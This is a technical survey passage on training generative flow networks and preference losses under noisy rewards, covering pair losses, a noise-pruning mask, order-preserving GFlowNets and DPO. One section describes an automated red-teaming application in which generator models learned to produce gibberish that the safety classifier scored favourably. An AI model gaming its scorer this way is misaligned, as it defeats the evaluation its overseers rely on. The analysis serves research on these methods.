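Other systematic errors do not cancel. If the scorer returns the square root of each reward, the log differences halve, and the three outputs with rewards 1, 2 and 5 get probabilities of 0.215, 0.304 and 0.481 under the policy instead of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. Adding 1 to every reward also flattens the distribution, to 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55.

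### Noise added before the logarithm

When a scorer's errors average to zero in R instead of log R, taking the logarithm causes a bias, as in the earlier example where B scored 1 or 3. The size of the bias depends on the reward. For a small error ε with variance s²,

log(R + ε) ≈ log R + ε/R − ε²/(2R²).

The average log reward is therefore too low by about s²/(2R²), and its standard deviation is about s/R. Both are largest for outputs with low rewards. The table shows the effect when the scorer adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability.

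| Output | True R | Average error in log R | Standard deviation of log R | Correct probability | Learned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.14 | 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| B | 2 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| C | 5 | −0.005 | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.640 |

A loses about a ninth of its probability. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) attributes this behaviour of trajectory balance to its squared loss, which always fits the average of its target. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, state that the policy therefore samples in proportion to exp(E[log R]), the geometric mean of the reward. The pair loss has the same optimum because it also squares a difference of logarithms.

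The geometric mean penalises outputs whose scores vary. This affects the method of Kwon and colleagues, who define the reward as an average over a second model's random responses but allow only one query per output. Zhang, Pan and colleagues avoid the problem by learning a distribution for the flow at each step and sampling in proportion to its average. Their method can also be set to avoid risk. On a grid where some high-reward regions occasionally gave a very low reward, a version that used only the worst 10% of outcomes entered those regions least often and still found all the safe peaks.

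Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, bounds the damage when each output has one fixed error, drawn with mean zero and variance σ² and small compared with the reward. The KL divergence between the learned and the correct distribution is on average at most

(σ²/2)(1/R_min² + n/Z²),

where R_min is the smallest reward and n the number of outputs. The bound has the right shape but can be loose. For the three outputs it gives 0.52σ², whereas expanding the divergence for small errors gives about 0.083σ². Yu's other bounds, on the loss and on the number of samples needed, grow as 1/R_min⁴. The fourth power comes from a different version of trajectory balance, which squares Zπ(y)/R(y) − 1 instead of the logarithm of Zπ(y)/R(y), so those bounds do not carry over directly to the losses here.

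Yu recommends adding a small constant to all rewards to raise R_min. This reduces the noise in the logarithm but flattens the target, as in the example where adding 1 cut C's share to 0.55. Yu also suggests multiplying all rewards by a constant, which helps only if the noise in the rewards stays the same size. Multiplying scores after measuring them also multiplies their errors, so the noise in the logarithm stays the same.

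### The mask and its optimum

Kwon and colleagues call their rule Noisy Gradient Pruning. It multiplies the pair loss by an indicator:

1[|log R(y₁) − log R(y₂)| > δ] × (f(y₁) − f(y₂))².

Training uses a pair only if its log rewards differ by more than a threshold δ. The idea is that a smaller difference is probably noise, so the policy should not learn from it. The thresholds used were 0.1 and 0.5. With δ = 0.5, one reward must be more than about 1.65 times the other. If rewards range from 0 to 1, training therefore never directly compares two outputs that both score above 0.61.

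They prove that the mask can leave the optimum unchanged. The proof uses a graph in which each output is a point and a line joins two outputs whenever the mask retains the pair. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins any two outputs, the masked loss is zero only when π(y) = R(y)/Z. Zero loss makes the residuals equal at both ends of every line, and therefore along every path, so all outputs have the same residual. The rest of the proof is the same as for the unmasked loss.

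The three outputs A, B and C have log rewards of 0, 0.69 and 1.61. With δ = 0.5 the mask retains all three pairs, but with δ = 1 it retains only the pair A and C, so the graph is no longer connected. The loss is then zero whenever C is five times as probable as A, regardless of B's probability.

B's final probability depends on its initial probability. If the policy has one adjustable logit per output, a comparison of A with C never changes B's logit. Starting from equal probabilities, gradient descent takes B to 0.27, which happens to be close to the correct 0.25. If B starts at 0.8 and the other two at 0.1 each, B ends at 0.75. In a neural network the outputs share parameters, so training on A and C would also change B's logit, but it would not systematically move B's probability towards the correct value.

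### A simple condition for connection

The graph is connected if the highest log reward, M, exceeds the lowest, m, by more than 2δ. The distances from any output's log reward to m and to M add up to M − m, so at least one exceeds δ. Every output therefore has a line to the lowest or the highest output, and those two have a line to each other.

By the same argument, if M − m lies between δ and 2δ, only outputs whose log rewards are within δ of both m and M become disconnected. Such an output has no lines, because every other log reward also lies between m and M. The remaining outputs stay connected to one another. As δ grows, outputs of middling reward therefore lose their connections first, one at a time, while the best and the worst stay connected until δ reaches M − m and the mask removes every pair. In the example, the simple condition guarantees a connected graph for δ below 0.80, but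 the graph actually stays connected up to 0.92.

Kwon and colleagues instead offer an analogy with random graphs, in which each pair of points is joined independently with probability p. A random graph with n points is very likely to be connected if p exceeds (ln n)/n. This threshold is about 0.003 for the roughly 2,500 distinct outputs in a training run, and they expect the mask to keep a far larger share of pairs.

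But the lines in the mask's graph are not independent, because 2,500 rewards determine all three million of them. Suppose 250 outputs have a log reward of 0, another 250 have 1.5, and the remaining 2,000 have 0.75. With δ = 1, the mask retains 2% of pairs, over six times the random-graph threshold, but the 2,000 outputs at 0.75 have no lines. The random-graph analogy can also be too pessimistic. One output with a log reward far below all the others connects the whole graph, even if the mask retains only the 0.08% of pairs that include it.

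The range condition is also easier to check. A single pair whose true log rewards differ by more than 2δ proves that the graph of all outputs is connected, no matter how many outputs remain unsampled. Connected batches don't prove this, as Kwon and colleagues note.

#### Weakly connected graphs

A connected graph guarantees the right optimum, but noise can still make it hard to reach. Statisticians have studied this problem in ranking. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) describes giving each item a value so that the differences between values fit the observed comparisons as closely as possible. The masked pair loss does this with log π(y) as the value. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that in standard parametric models, the values can be recovered exactly if the graph is connected and there is unlimited data for each line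 in the graph.

With limited data, the error depends on the layout of the graph. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) relates the error to the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which items have been compared. Take 12 outputs, and suppose each comparison has an independent error with variance v. If every pair is compared, the estimated difference between two outputs has variance v/6. If every comparison involves the same output, the estimated difference between two of the others has variance 2v, twelve times as much. Raising δ moves the graph from the first layout towards the second, because a larger share of the retained pairs involve an extreme output.

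### Choosing pairs by noisy rewards

The proposition assumes that the mask and the loss both use the true rewards. In practice both use observed rewards, which contain errors, and the consequences depend on whether those errors change between observations.

If each output's reward has a fixed error, the mask does not change the optimum. The proposition then applies to the observed rewards, so the masked loss is zero only when the policy is proportional to them, errors included. Removing comparisons does not correct these errors, because the remaining comparisons use the same wrong scores.

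If the errors are redrawn each time, the unmasked loss already has the right expected gradient, and the mask introduces a bias. For example, two outputs might have true log rewards that differ by 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each and a threshold of 0.5. The observed gap averages 0.3, but the mask keeps a pair only when noise has made the gap look larger. It keeps about 35% of observations, and their average gap is 0.65. If these were the only two outputs, training with the mask would give the better one a probability of 0.66 instead of 0.57.

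The mask also reduces ranking errors. Without it, 24% of observations rank the two outputs the wrong way round, compared with only 9% of those it retains. This would help a method that used only the order of the two outputs, but the squared loss also fits the size of the gap, which the mask exaggerates.

This is the winner's curse, familiar from medical research, where journals prefer to publish effects large enough to be statistically significant. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves that such a filter makes effects look larger on average than they are, and that the exaggeration grows with more noise, a higher threshold or a smaller true effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured a similar exaggeration in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a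 rewrite if it scores better. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on separate questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher.

The bias is much smaller when some pairs have large gaps. For the three outputs with rewards 1, 2 and 5, the same noise and threshold inflate the gap between A and B from 0.69 to 0.91. But the mask almost always keeps the pair A and C, whose observed gap is nearly unbiased, and this limits the overall error. If training samples all three equally often, the masked loss is lowest at probabilities of 0.115, 0.250 and 0.635, which are within about one percentage point of the correct values.

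#### Possible corrections

Van Zwet and Cator recommend shrinking the estimates. If the true gaps have mean zero and variance τ², and the noise has variance v, the correction multiplies each observed gap by τ²/(τ² + v). When the two variances are equal, this halves the retained gap of 0.65 to 0.33, close to the true 0.3. But it would also turn a true gap of 1 into about 0.55, because the correction is right only on average over all pairs. Hu and Tang found that shrinking worked well for their averages. With 16 questions, it reduced the error in the winning rewrites' average measured advantage from 5.0 points to 0.6.

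Another option is to score each output twice, using one score to decide whether to keep the pair and the other in the loss. The second score's error is independent of the decision, so the reward gaps in the kept pairs are correct on average. But averaging the two scores instead would halve the noise variance without a mask or selection bias.

### What a small reward gap leaves out

When a policy should match a distribution, a pair with close rewards can still give a large training signal, because the signal is the difference between residuals, which also depends on the policy's probabilities. If two outputs both have a reward of 5 and the policy produces one a hundred times as often as the other, their residuals differ by log 100 ≈ 4.6, about eleven times the noise in the earlier example. The mask discards this comparison because the rewards are equal.

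If the graph is connected, other comparisons can still correct the imbalance, but more slowly. Suppose a batch of 12 contains 11 outputs with the same high reward and one with a low reward. The mask removes all 55 comparisons among the high-reward outputs and keeps only the 11 comparisons with the low-reward output. The correction to an imbalance between two equally good outputs is then one twelfth of its usual strength. This is a drawback for a method meant to produce varied outputs, because variety largely means spreading probability over outputs of similar quality.

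The mask also removes noise inefficiently. With the same noise and δ = 0.5, it discards 76% of all comparisons between equally good outputs, but only 29% of the noise variance they contribute, because the comparisons it keeps have the largest errors.

If the noise enters before the logarithm, the mask can discard cleaner comparisons and keep noisier ones. In the table above, C's log reward is more than five times as precise as A's. A comparison between two outputs like C would be the least noisy available, but the mask would usually discard it and keep comparisons between C and A.

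### The noisy grid

Kwon and colleagues tested the mask on a 16×16 grid with four peaks. Each peak has a reward of 10, which falls by a factor of e with each unit of distance from the peak. The scorer adds noise each time the policy observes a reward. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learned and true distributions, which is zero when the two are identical.

Trajectory balance did not adequately cover one of the peaks, while the pair loss covered all four reasonably well with and without the mask. The final divergences were all low, and the mask's main reported advantage was faster convergence. A sweep over thresholds gave the following results.

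| Threshold δ | Connected batches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | All | Similar low divergence |
| 3 | About 60% | Slow and unstable, but ended close to the others |
| Above 3 | None | Did not converge; broke down completely by δ = 6 |

The range condition predicts this well. The log reward is 2.30 at a peak and −3.35 in the corner farthest from all the peaks, a range of about 5.7, so the condition guarantees a connected graph for δ below about 2.8.

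Training's success at δ = 3 is more surprising, since the true rewards leave some cells with no lines at that threshold. Noise probably explains it. Cells two steps across and two steps up from a peak lie about 2.8 below the highest log reward and 2.8 above the lowest. If each log reward has noise of standard deviation 0.3, the observed gap to either extreme exceeds 3 roughly a third of the time, which reconnects these cells intermittently. At δ = 4, the same comparisons would exceed the threshold only a few times in a thousand.

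The 60% figure is only a rough guide to the graph of all the cells. Kwon and colleagues treat the connectivity of batches as equal to that of the whole grid because both have 256 elements. But 256 uniform random draws from the 256 cells cover only about 63% of them on average, and a policy that concentrates on the peaks covers fewer.

The experiment is also hard to interpret because the paper describes the noise in two ways. In the main text, small random noise multiplies the reward. Every log reward then has the same average error, which cancels in the comparison, so the unmasked loss has the correct optimum. In the appendix, the scorer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it adds this to the reward itself, the standard deviation is almost nine times the true reward of 0.035 in the far corner, and the observed reward there is negative nearly half the time. The logarithm would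 then be undefined without some further adjustment. Adding the noise to the log reward would avoid this problem and have much the same effect as multiplying. The good results at low thresholds suggest that the noise either multiplied the reward or was added to its log. In both cases, the experiment provides little evidence about noise that affects low rewards most.

### Five losses on a language model

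The main application is automated safety testing, in which one language model searches for weaknesses in another and a classifier scores the results. Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 outputs with each trained model, counted those with an average score above 0.5 as successes, and grouped similar successes to count the distinct ones.

| Loss | Distinct successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance (learned Z) | 67 | 85.8% |
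| Batch mean in place of log Z | 106 | 91.4% |
| Batch median in place of log Z | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pair loss | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pair loss with mask | 121 | 92.2% |

The three unmasked losses without a learned Z found about 60% more distinct successes than trajectory balance, and adding the mask to the pair loss raised the number by another 12%.

The evidence for the mask is much weaker than the evidence against the learned Z. The comparison gives one figure per loss, and the mask's gain of 13 is about the size of the variation in the masked method's results elsewhere in the paper. The masked method averaged 134 distinct successes over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8, and scored 107 in a comparison of grouping methods, one fewer than the pair loss without the mask.

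The success rates also show how noisy the results are. Since the batch-mean loss and the unmasked pair loss are equivalent, their gap of 8.5 percentage points must come from chance or from the effective step size. The mask's apparent gain of 9.3 points is only slightly larger. Kwon and colleagues also varied the threshold and found the best results between 0.1 and 0.5, but they say that thresholds below 1 perform much like no mask.

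At δ = 7 the success rate stayed about the same, but the number of distinct successes fell sharply. This makes sense because a pair is kept only if its rewards differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Such pairs are enough to learn which outputs fail, but they carry little information about how often to produce each successful output.

Kwon and colleagues report that all batches stayed connected at δ = 1, where the mask removed less than 30% of pairs. Part of the reason may be a separate filter for meaningless text, which assigns a log reward of −300 to anything it rejects. A single rejected output in a batch is linked to every accepted one, so the graph is connected at any ordinary threshold. These links have little practical value for comparing the accepted outputs with each other, because equal residuals would require the rejected output to be around e³⁰⁰ times less probable than the others,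 and comparisons with it mainly raise the probabilities of all the accepted outputs together.

That filter, which rejects text if its least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference model, made more difference than any change to the loss. The classifier tended to score gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3. When its raw scores were the reward, models trained with trajectory balance and with the pair loss both learned to produce gibberish and found no successes. Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability for the text raised the counts to 14 and 20 respectively, and the filter raised them to 67 and 108.

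Cancelling Z could not have prevented the failure, because the classifier's error differs between gibberish and ordinary text and so remains in the comparison. Masking would not have prevented it either. If gibberish scores 0.25 and an ordinary unsuccessful output scores 0.01, their log rewards differ by 3.2, so the pair counts as a clear difference in quality and the mask keeps it.

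## Order-preserving flow networks, which see only which sample is better

A mask drops the comparisons with the smallest reward gaps, but the pair loss still fits the size of every gap that remains. Chen and Mauch (2023), in *Order-Preserving GFlowNets*, ignore the sizes and train only on which output is better. They did this for practical reasons unrelated to noise. Some tasks have several objectives and no agreed way to combine them into one reward. In others, the exact score takes a lot of computation, such as the final accuracy of a neural network that must first be trained. Even with a single score that is easy to compute, users of generative flow networks usually sample in proportion to some power of it to favour the best outputs, and the right power differs from task to task.

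### The loss

For a pair of outputs, the label gives probability 1 to the better one and 0 to the other, or ½ to each if they tie. The model's own probability for y₁ is R̂(y₁)/(R̂(y₁) + R̂(y₂)), where R̂ is a learned reward. The loss is the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the label, which for a clear winner y₁ is

log(1 + R̂(y₂)/R̂(y₁)).

R̂ needs no network of its own. Trajectory balance asks for Z π(y) = R(y), and Chen and Mauch use the equation in reverse. They define R̂(y) = Z_θ π(y), the reward for which the current policy would already be correct. Z_θ then cancels in the ratio, and the loss becomes

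−log σ(log π(y₁) − log π(y₂)),

the Bradley–Terry formula with log π as the reward. Z_θ gets no gradient at all, so it keeps its initial value and could be deleted.

When several construction sequences lead to the same output, the method computes R̂ from one of them, as Z_θ times the sequence's forward probability divided by its backward probability. Averaged over the backward policy, this equals Z_θ π(y), but a single sequence may give a different value. The method also works with losses that balance flows step by step, where the flow into each output is learned directly and the order loss is added with an adjustable weight.

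### A geometric progression in rank

Take n + 1 outputs with different scores, from the worst, y₀, to the best, yₙ. Compare only neighbours in the ranking, and restrict R̂ to values between 1/γ and 1. Chen and Mauch prove that the loss is then lowest at

R̂(yᵢ) = γ^(i/n − 1),

so each output gets γ^(1/n) times the reward of the one below it. To see why, write dᵢ for the gap in log R̂ between neighbours. The loss is the sum of log(1 + e^(−dᵢ)), and the gaps can add up to at most log γ. Each term falls as its gap widens, but with diminishing returns, so the best choice is to use the whole range and divide it equally. The minimum is n log(1 + γ^(−1/n)). Chen and Mauch print n log(1 + 1/γ), which is right only for n = 1, but the slip does not affect the progression.

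The result does not depend on the sizes of the true rewards. The table uses γ = 100 and the earlier outputs with rewards 1, 2 and 5.

| Scorer's error | A, B, C in proportion to the observed reward | A, B, C from order alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | 0.009, 0.09, 0.90 |
| Returns the square root | 0.215, 0.304, 0.481 | 0.009, 0.09, 0.90 |
| Adds 1 to everything | 0.18, 0.27, 0.55 | 0.009, 0.09, 0.90 |
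| Gives B 5.1 instead of 2 | 0.09, 0.46, 0.45 | 0.009, 0.90, 0.09 |

Errors of scale bias the pair loss but do no harm here. A consistent error that changes the order does more damage here, because a tiny difference between samples counts as much as a huge one. The method also cannot distinguish a task where B is nearly as good as C from one where B is nearly worthless.

In practice nobody fixes γ. The loss keeps falling as γ grows, so it has no minimum, and the policy moves towards producing only the best output. With two outputs, one logit each and plain gradient descent, the ratio of their probabilities grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Chen and Mauch present this as an advantage, since the policy explores widely at first and concentrates later. However, the final distribution then depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

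In practice, training compares random pairs, not just neighbours, which changes the shape only slightly. With four outputs and γ = 1,000, comparing all six pairs gives ratios between neighbours of about 9.6, 10.8 and 9.6, instead of 10 each. On a 32×32 grid, Chen and Mauch found that log R̂ was approximately linear in rank and steepened during training. It was steepest near the top, where the policy had collected more samples.

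With ties, the progression is only piecewise geometric. If R̂ rises by a factor of α at each strict step, the theorem gives a factor of (α − 1)/(α + 3) between tied neighbours. For α = 5 this factor is one half, so one of two equally good outputs gets twice the reward of the other. This difference is an artefact of comparing only neighbours within a limited range, and it shrinks as α grows.

#### Rank without pairs

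A policy can also learn from rank one output at a time. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, replace each score by its quantile q, the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scorer's scale. The normalising constant for the target π_ref exp(q/β)/Z is therefore the same for every prompt:

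Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Z is known exactly, so there is no need to cancel it. This target is also exponential in rank. With a uniform reference policy, it has the same form as Chen and Mauch's progression, with γ = e^(1/β). For β = 0.1, γ is about 22,000 and stays constant throughout training.

The drawback is that estimating the quantiles requires sampling and scoring reference answers for every prompt. On LeetCode programming problems, this method raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 26.1% for REBEL, which fits reward differences.

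### Several objectives

One output dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outputs that no other output dominates. Chen and Mauch's label for a batch divides the probability equally among the members that no other member dominates. The model gives each member a probability equal to its R̂ divided by the sum of R̂ over the batch, so Z_θ cancels again.

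Pastor Pérez, Alonso García and Mauch (2025) point out in *Global-Order GFlowNets* that these labels can contradict one another. Suppose D scores (2, 1) on two objectives, E scores (3, 2) and F scores (1, 3). E dominates D, so the Pareto front is E and F. In pairwise comparisons, however, D ties with F and F ties with E, although E must beat D. No reward satisfies all three labels. Minimising the sum of the three losses gives D, E and F probabilities of 0.13, 0.59 and 0.28 instead of the intended 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and more training does not correct this.

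A batch with all three outputs would get the right label. The conflict arises when a batch contains a dominated output but none of the outputs that dominate it, so larger batches should reduce the conflict.

Pastor Pérez and colleagues remove the conflict by ranking all the collected outputs together. Their Global Rank method repeatedly finds and removes the Pareto front of the remaining outputs, and outputs removed earlier rank higher. They prove that an output always ranks above anything it dominates. A second method ranks outputs by their distance to the nearest point on the front. This order can violate dominance, although they describe it as consistent with it. If the front consists of (0, 10) and (10, 9), the point (5, 8) dominates (0, 8) but lies 5.1 from the front, while (0, 8) lies 2 away.

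On a 32×32 grid, Global Rank increased the share of samples on the true front by 5 to 16 percentage points for five of six pairs of objectives, and covered the same fraction of the front. With three objectives, the share rose from 69–79% to 90–97%. In one DNA design task, 1,280 samples from the order-preserving network contained only 18 distinct sequences, compared with 356 from a less computationally demanding variant of Global Rank that tracks only the front.

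The molecule results are mixed. For one pair of objectives, the order-preserving network contributed 15 points to the combined front of all the methods and Global Rank contributed 5. For another pair, the order-preserving network contributed none and Global Rank contributed 2. In one set of molecule tasks, the methods also trained for different numbers of steps, from 30,000 to 100,000. Pastor Pérez and colleagues themselves call the overall improvement small.

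### Finding the best outputs

Chen and Mauch's single-objective experiments measure how well the method finds top-scoring outputs, because it is not trained to sample from R/Z. The first uses a 64×64 grid in which every cell scores at least a fixed floor and the best cells score 2.5 more. Raising the floor leaves the order unchanged but flattens the target of trajectory balance. A perfect trajectory balance policy would land on a top cell 45% of the time with a floor of 0, and 10% with a floor of 1. At almost every floor, the order-preserving version visited fewer distinct cells before finding all the top regions, and it produced top cells more often. The higher frequency is partly due to the different targets, since even perfect trajectory balance training would not match it.

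In the second experiment, each output was a neural network architecture described by six operations, each chosen from five. The training signal was the architecture's accuracy after 12 epochs (passes through the data), and the final test was its accuracy after 200. On three image data sets, averaged over 200 runs, the order-preserving version found better architectures than trajectory balance for the same computing time, especially early on. It also beat trajectory balance trained on accuracy raised to powers from 4 to 128, so a badly chosen power does not explain the gain. Once trained, R̂ could also filter candidates with little computation. Drawing about eight and evaluating only the one with the highest R̂ made the search up to 300% more efficient.

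The third set has five design tasks, mostly molecules and DNA strings, each with between 65,536 and 97 billion possible outputs. Over three runs, the method found more of the optimal outputs than five other flow-network methods and four methods that maximise reward or sample by random search. The comparison used one preset power per task, so part of the method's advantage may come from its freedom to concentrate further on the best outputs.

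All these experiments derived the order from a numerical score. The future work listed in Chen and Mauch's 2024 slides includes finding a task where the order is much easier to obtain than the reward.

### Reversed comparisons

Suppose that each comparison comes out the wrong way round with probability ε. For two outputs whose log R̂ differ by d, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) log(1 + e^(−d)) + ε log(1 + e^d),

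which is lowest when σ(d) = 1 − ε. The better output is then (1 − ε)/ε times as probable as the other, or 9 times for ε = 0.1 and 99 times for ε = 0.01. Clean labels push this ratio to infinity, whereas noisy labels stop it at a finite value.

If training compares only neighbours in the ranking, every step has this ratio and the learned reward is still a geometric progression. Comparing all pairs makes the reward flatter. With ε = 0.1, C should beat A nine times in ten, but two steps with a ratio of 9 would make C win 81 times in 82. Training on all three pairs therefore gives a ratio of about 5.1 per step, so A, B and C have probabilities of 0.03, 0.16 and 0.81.

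With many outputs the effect is drastic. At the optimum, the best output's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its recorded win rate, so

average of R̂(y)/(R̂(best) + R̂(y)) over the other outputs = ε.

Each term is between 0.5 and 1 times R̂(y)/R̂(best), so the best output is between 1/(2ε) and 1/ε times as probable as the average of the others. With a million possible outputs and ε = 0.1, the best one appears at most about ten times in a million samples. This assumes that training draws pairs evenly and that the policy can represent any distribution. Drawing pairs from the policy itself does not remove the problem. The worst output still wins a share ε of its comparisons, and a similar calculation shows that it keeps at least ε times the average probability of the others.

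The learned order remains correct for any ε below one half, so R̂ could still serve as a filter. But the model no longer concentrates on good outputs, as it would after a long enough run on clean comparisons.

Errors that depend on the reward gap, however, carry information about reward magnitudes, which a noiseless order discards. If the comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with log R as the reward, the optimum is R̂ proportional to R. Other kinds of noise recover the magnitudes only in distorted form. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.3 in each log reward, C beats B 98.5% of the time, and training on this pair alone would give a reward ratio of 64 instead of 2.5. Doubling the standard deviation reduces the ratio to about 6.

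All this assumes that labelling errors are drawn afresh at each comparison. If a data set records each label once, the effect of a single flipped label can depend heavily on which pair it belongs to. Flipping the label between A and C creates a cycle, and the loss is lowest when all three outputs are equally likely. Flipping the label between B and C leaves a consistent but wrong order, and the policy moves towards producing only B.

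No published study seems to have measured these effects. Neither Chen and Mauch nor Pastor Pérez and colleagues report a test with deliberately reversed labels, and Yu's bounds concern noise in numerical rewards.

The architecture search comes closest to a test of noisy comparisons, since accuracy after 12 epochs is an imperfect guide to accuracy after 200. On an earlier version of the same benchmark, *RANK-NOSH* (2021) found that the rank correlation between partly and fully trained architectures reached 0.6 after a few epochs and then rose steadily. If the two accuracies were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.6 would mean that about 29% of random pairs were in the wrong order. The method still found good architectures despite errors of this kind. But the errors are systematic, because a given architecture has the same 12-epoch accuracy every time, and Chen and Mauch did not train a version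 on the 200-epoch order to measure how much the errors affected the results.

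## Direct preference optimisation

Developers of language models use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is closely related to the order-preserving loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method. Both losses train a policy on which of two outputs is better, but DPO adds a reference policy and a coefficient β that sets the penalty for drifting from it. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the two losses are identical.

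Direct preference optimisation (DPO) was an attempt to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons. They then train the policy to maximise that reward, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), drawing new samples from the policy throughout. DPO replaces both stages with supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons.

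### Deriving the loss

The starting point is the target policy for a reward r with a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

RLHF starts with r and looks for π*. Rafailov and colleagues solve the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to the prompt x. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to the same prompt, it cancels in the difference r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), which is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the margin

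m = β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)),

and the model's probability for the recorded label is σ(m). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(m), averaged over the data set. If the reward differences were known, one could fit m to them by least squares, which is the squared pair loss again.

The change of variables does not rule out any Bradley–Terry preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from the reward gives this form and changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

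### The update on one pair

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)].

A training step therefore pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−m) is the probability the model currently gives the opposite label, so pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

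Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, and β = 0.5. Training starts at the reference policy, so the margin m is 0, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the factor is 0.5. If the two probabilities later reach 0.3 and 0.2, the chosen answer is 1.5 times as likely as at the start and the rejected one is half as likely. The margin is then 0.5 × log 3 ≈ 0.55, the loss is 0.46 and the factor has dropped to 0.37.

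If judges choose the first answer 80% of the time, the loss is lowest at σ(m) = 0.8, or m = log 4. With β = 0.5, the odds in favour of the first answer then rise by a factor of 4^(1/β) = 16, from 1:2 to 8:1. With β = 0.1, the factor would be about a million. A small β can therefore turn a moderate majority among judges into near certainty in the policy, as the KL-regularised target prescribes.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO did. It matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

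### Scores without a common zero

After training, β log(π/π_ref) can serve as a score for any answer. It equals the reward minus β log Z(x), so its zero point depends on the prompt. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, the reference policy answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. A perfectly trained policy gives these scores:

| Prompt | Correct answer (reward 1) | Incorrect answer (reward 0) |
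|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Hard | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Within each row the difference is 1, as it should be. Comparing scores between rows is misleading, because the two correct answers have equal rewards but very different scores. The score measures how much better an answer is than what the reference policy usually produces for that prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning from one prompt to the next. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* about any reward model trained on Bradley–Terry comparisons.

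This matters when someone reuses the scores outside a comparison, as Fu, He and colleagues (2026) did in *GenRM-Flow*. They worked with video models based on flow matching, which start from random noise and turn it into a video by repeatedly following a predicted velocity. A convenient formula for log π is not available for such a model, so they use the error in the predicted velocity, L_θ, as a stand-in for −log π. The DPO loss becomes

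−log σ(β[(L_ref(y_w) − L_θ(y_w)) − (L_ref(y_l) − L_θ(y_l))]),

averaged over noise levels. Training lowers the loss by reducing the prediction error on preferred videos relative to rejected ones. The stand-in is only approximate. Up to a weighting and a constant, the velocity error bounds −log π from above, and the difference between two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the difference between the quantities themselves.

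Fu and colleagues trained on about 80,000 human comparisons of videos. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the resulting scores were higher for the preferred video in 89.0% of held-out pairs. A separate scoring network attached to the same generator reached 82.6%, and a vision-language model reached 78.3%. Z(x) cancels in this test because both videos in a pair come from the same prompt.

The missing offset does not cancel when reinforcement learning uses each video's score on its own. Training on the raw scores collapsed within about 250 steps. Training was stable when Fu and colleagues standardised the scores within each group of videos from one prompt, or turned them into softmax weights, which add up to one within the group. They attribute the collapse to the scale of the scores varying across prompts and noise levels. The missing offset could also be the cause, since both remedies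 remove it as well as changing the scale. Subtracting only the group mean would have separated the two explanations.

### When both answers lose probability

The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.2 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, a policy with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.1 has the same loss as the one with 0.3 and 0.2, because 0.75/0.25 = 1.5/0.5 = 3. But under the first policy, the chosen answer is also less likely than under the reference, and the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.4 to 0.75. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

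It can't happen when a policy with a separate logit for each answer trains on a single pair. A step then raises the chosen answer's logit, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the rest alone, so the chosen answer must gain probability. In a neural network, however, answers share parameters. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying a vector for the token with a vector for the context, the hidden state. Razin and colleagues show that training on one pair of tokens changes the log probability of any other token z in proportion to

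W_z · (W_w − W_l),

apart from a term common to all of them, where W is a token's vector.

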